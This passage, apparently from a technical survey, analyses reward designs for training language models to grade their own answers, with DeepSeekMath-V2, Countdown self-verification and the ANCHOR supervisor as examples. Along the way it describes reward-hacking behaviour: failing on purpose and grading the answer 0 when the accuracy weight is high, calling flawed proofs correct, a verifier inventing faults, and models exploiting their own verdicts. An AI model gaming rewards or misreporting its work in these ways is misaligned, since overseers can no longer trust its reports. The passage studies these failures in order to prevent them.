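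Mixing confidence rewards with rewards for correct answers does not always help. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with equal weight on the two, and it solved 63.2% of MATH500, against 63.6% with correct answers alone and 61.2% with confidence alone. A model trained on confidence for one pass through the training problems and on correct answers for the next solved 67.2%, against 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. This schedule amounts to dropping the weight on confidence to zero halfway through training. Its advantage is 14 problems out of 500, which could be chance. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) found that the choice of confidence reward mattered far less in a method that combined confidence with another form of training than in training on confidence alone.

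### Rewarding an accurate grade

A developer who has an outside score can use it to make honest grading pay. The grade then earns more the closer it is to the outside score:

reward = (1 − λ)·e + λ·(1 − |g − e|)

If the answer deserves 0.2, a grade of 0.2 now earns the full λ and a grade of 1 earns only 0.2λ.

The model does not know the outside score in advance, so its best grade depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right, and the outside score will be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the formula above, a grade of 0.6 earns an average of 0.52λ and a grade of 1 earns 0.60λ, so the model does best by rounding its grade to the more likely result. If the penalty were the square of the difference, a grade of 0.6 would earn an average of 0.76λ and a grade of 1 would earn 0.60λ, so the best grade would be the true probability.

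Putting too much weight λ on accurate grading creates a new problem, because a model can always accurately grade an answer it got wrong on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer graded 0 earns λ. A serious attempt graded 1 earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so with a 60% chance of success it earns 0.6 on average. At λ = 0.76, the model would do better to fail deliberately and grade its answer 0. A model can also make a serious attempt and grade it 0, which earns λ + (1 − 2λ)·q on average, where q is the chance of success. If q is above 0, this beats deliberate failure whenever λ is below one half.

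DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, uses a reward of this kind with λ = 0.24. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe why it needed one. When they asked an earlier version to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore trained the model to write an assessment after each proof, ending in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it with

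0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment)

They set the reward to zero if the response was not in the required format. The separate verifier supplies the proof score and judges the quality of the assessment. If the assessment itself gets full marks, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
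| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. The reward for a complete proof is much larger, so the model has a reason to look for mistakes and fix them before it finishes.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier to match scores that mathematicians had given to sample proofs. They realised that it could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it, so they trained a second checker, again on experts' ratings, to judge whether the faults were real. With this checker in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

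The model's own scores then helped pick out better proofs. Shao and colleagues had it write 32 proofs of each candidate problem for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and choose the one it scored highest. The verifier rated the chosen proofs considerably higher than the average proof. Mathematicians graded the model's competition results, which included complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Those results also relied on long searches that compared many proofs, so they do not show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

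### How much outside checking is needed

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed less human grading as training went on. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier replaced human graders, and spot checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with experts. But the verifier was not fully independent of the model it graded, because each round trained the proof writer from a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier started from a version that combined both skills. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. Agreement between the two would not reveal these, so people still have to check some proofs, as the mathematicians did here.

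In principle, rare checks are enough to keep self-grades honest. Suppose an outside scorer checks a random fraction f of the answers, and a self-grade earns a reward only on those. The expected reward for a grade g is f·λ·(1 − |g − e|), where e is the outside score and λ scales the reward. The best grade is the same for every f above 0, although a smaller f gives a weaker signal and slower learning. If unchecked grades earned λ·g instead of nothing, a model with a worthless answer would get an average of (1 − f)·λ for claiming success and f·λ for admitting failure, so admitting failure would earn more only if the scorer checked more than half of the answers. Both results assume that the model cannot tell which answers the scorer will check.

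Some tasks need almost no outside checking because solutions are much easier to check than to find. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. They had small Qwen3 models judge their own solutions and used those verdicts as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and the number of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that was better at following instructions started above 60% and finished above 80%. A confidence reward did much worse on the same puzzles. Proofs and summaries are harder to check than Countdown solutions.

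He and colleagues repeated training with majority voting on problem sets of different sizes, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Even training on 32 problems where the majority was almost always wrong improved the model's results on other competition problems. This makes internal rewards fairly safe for brief practice on a few dozen problems, such as the questions of a particular test. For longer training, a developer needs at least a small set of problems with known answers to detect when accuracy begins to fall, because the internal reward keeps rising.

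An outside supervisor can also check things that the reward leaves out. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to two systems that invent their own training tasks, solve them and check the results automatically. These checks test whether a solution works, but not whether the model is becoming less safe. The supervisor is a separate language model that reviews the training and writes comments into the instructions for later steps, without revealing any solutions.

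In one of the systems, R-Zero, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 12.8% to 7.9%. On a separate test, resistance to reward hacking rose from 34.1% to 73.2%. It had been 61.0% before self-training, so self-training had reduced it. Coding performance fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.6%. Fixed safety instructions without a supervisor brought much smaller improvements.

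The main experiments used comments on every step, but Shi and colleagues found that commenting at low to moderate frequencies gave nearly the same gains. Comments on the results of running the code helped more than comments on the model's plans or reasoning. Stronger supervisors gave better results, though with diminishing returns.
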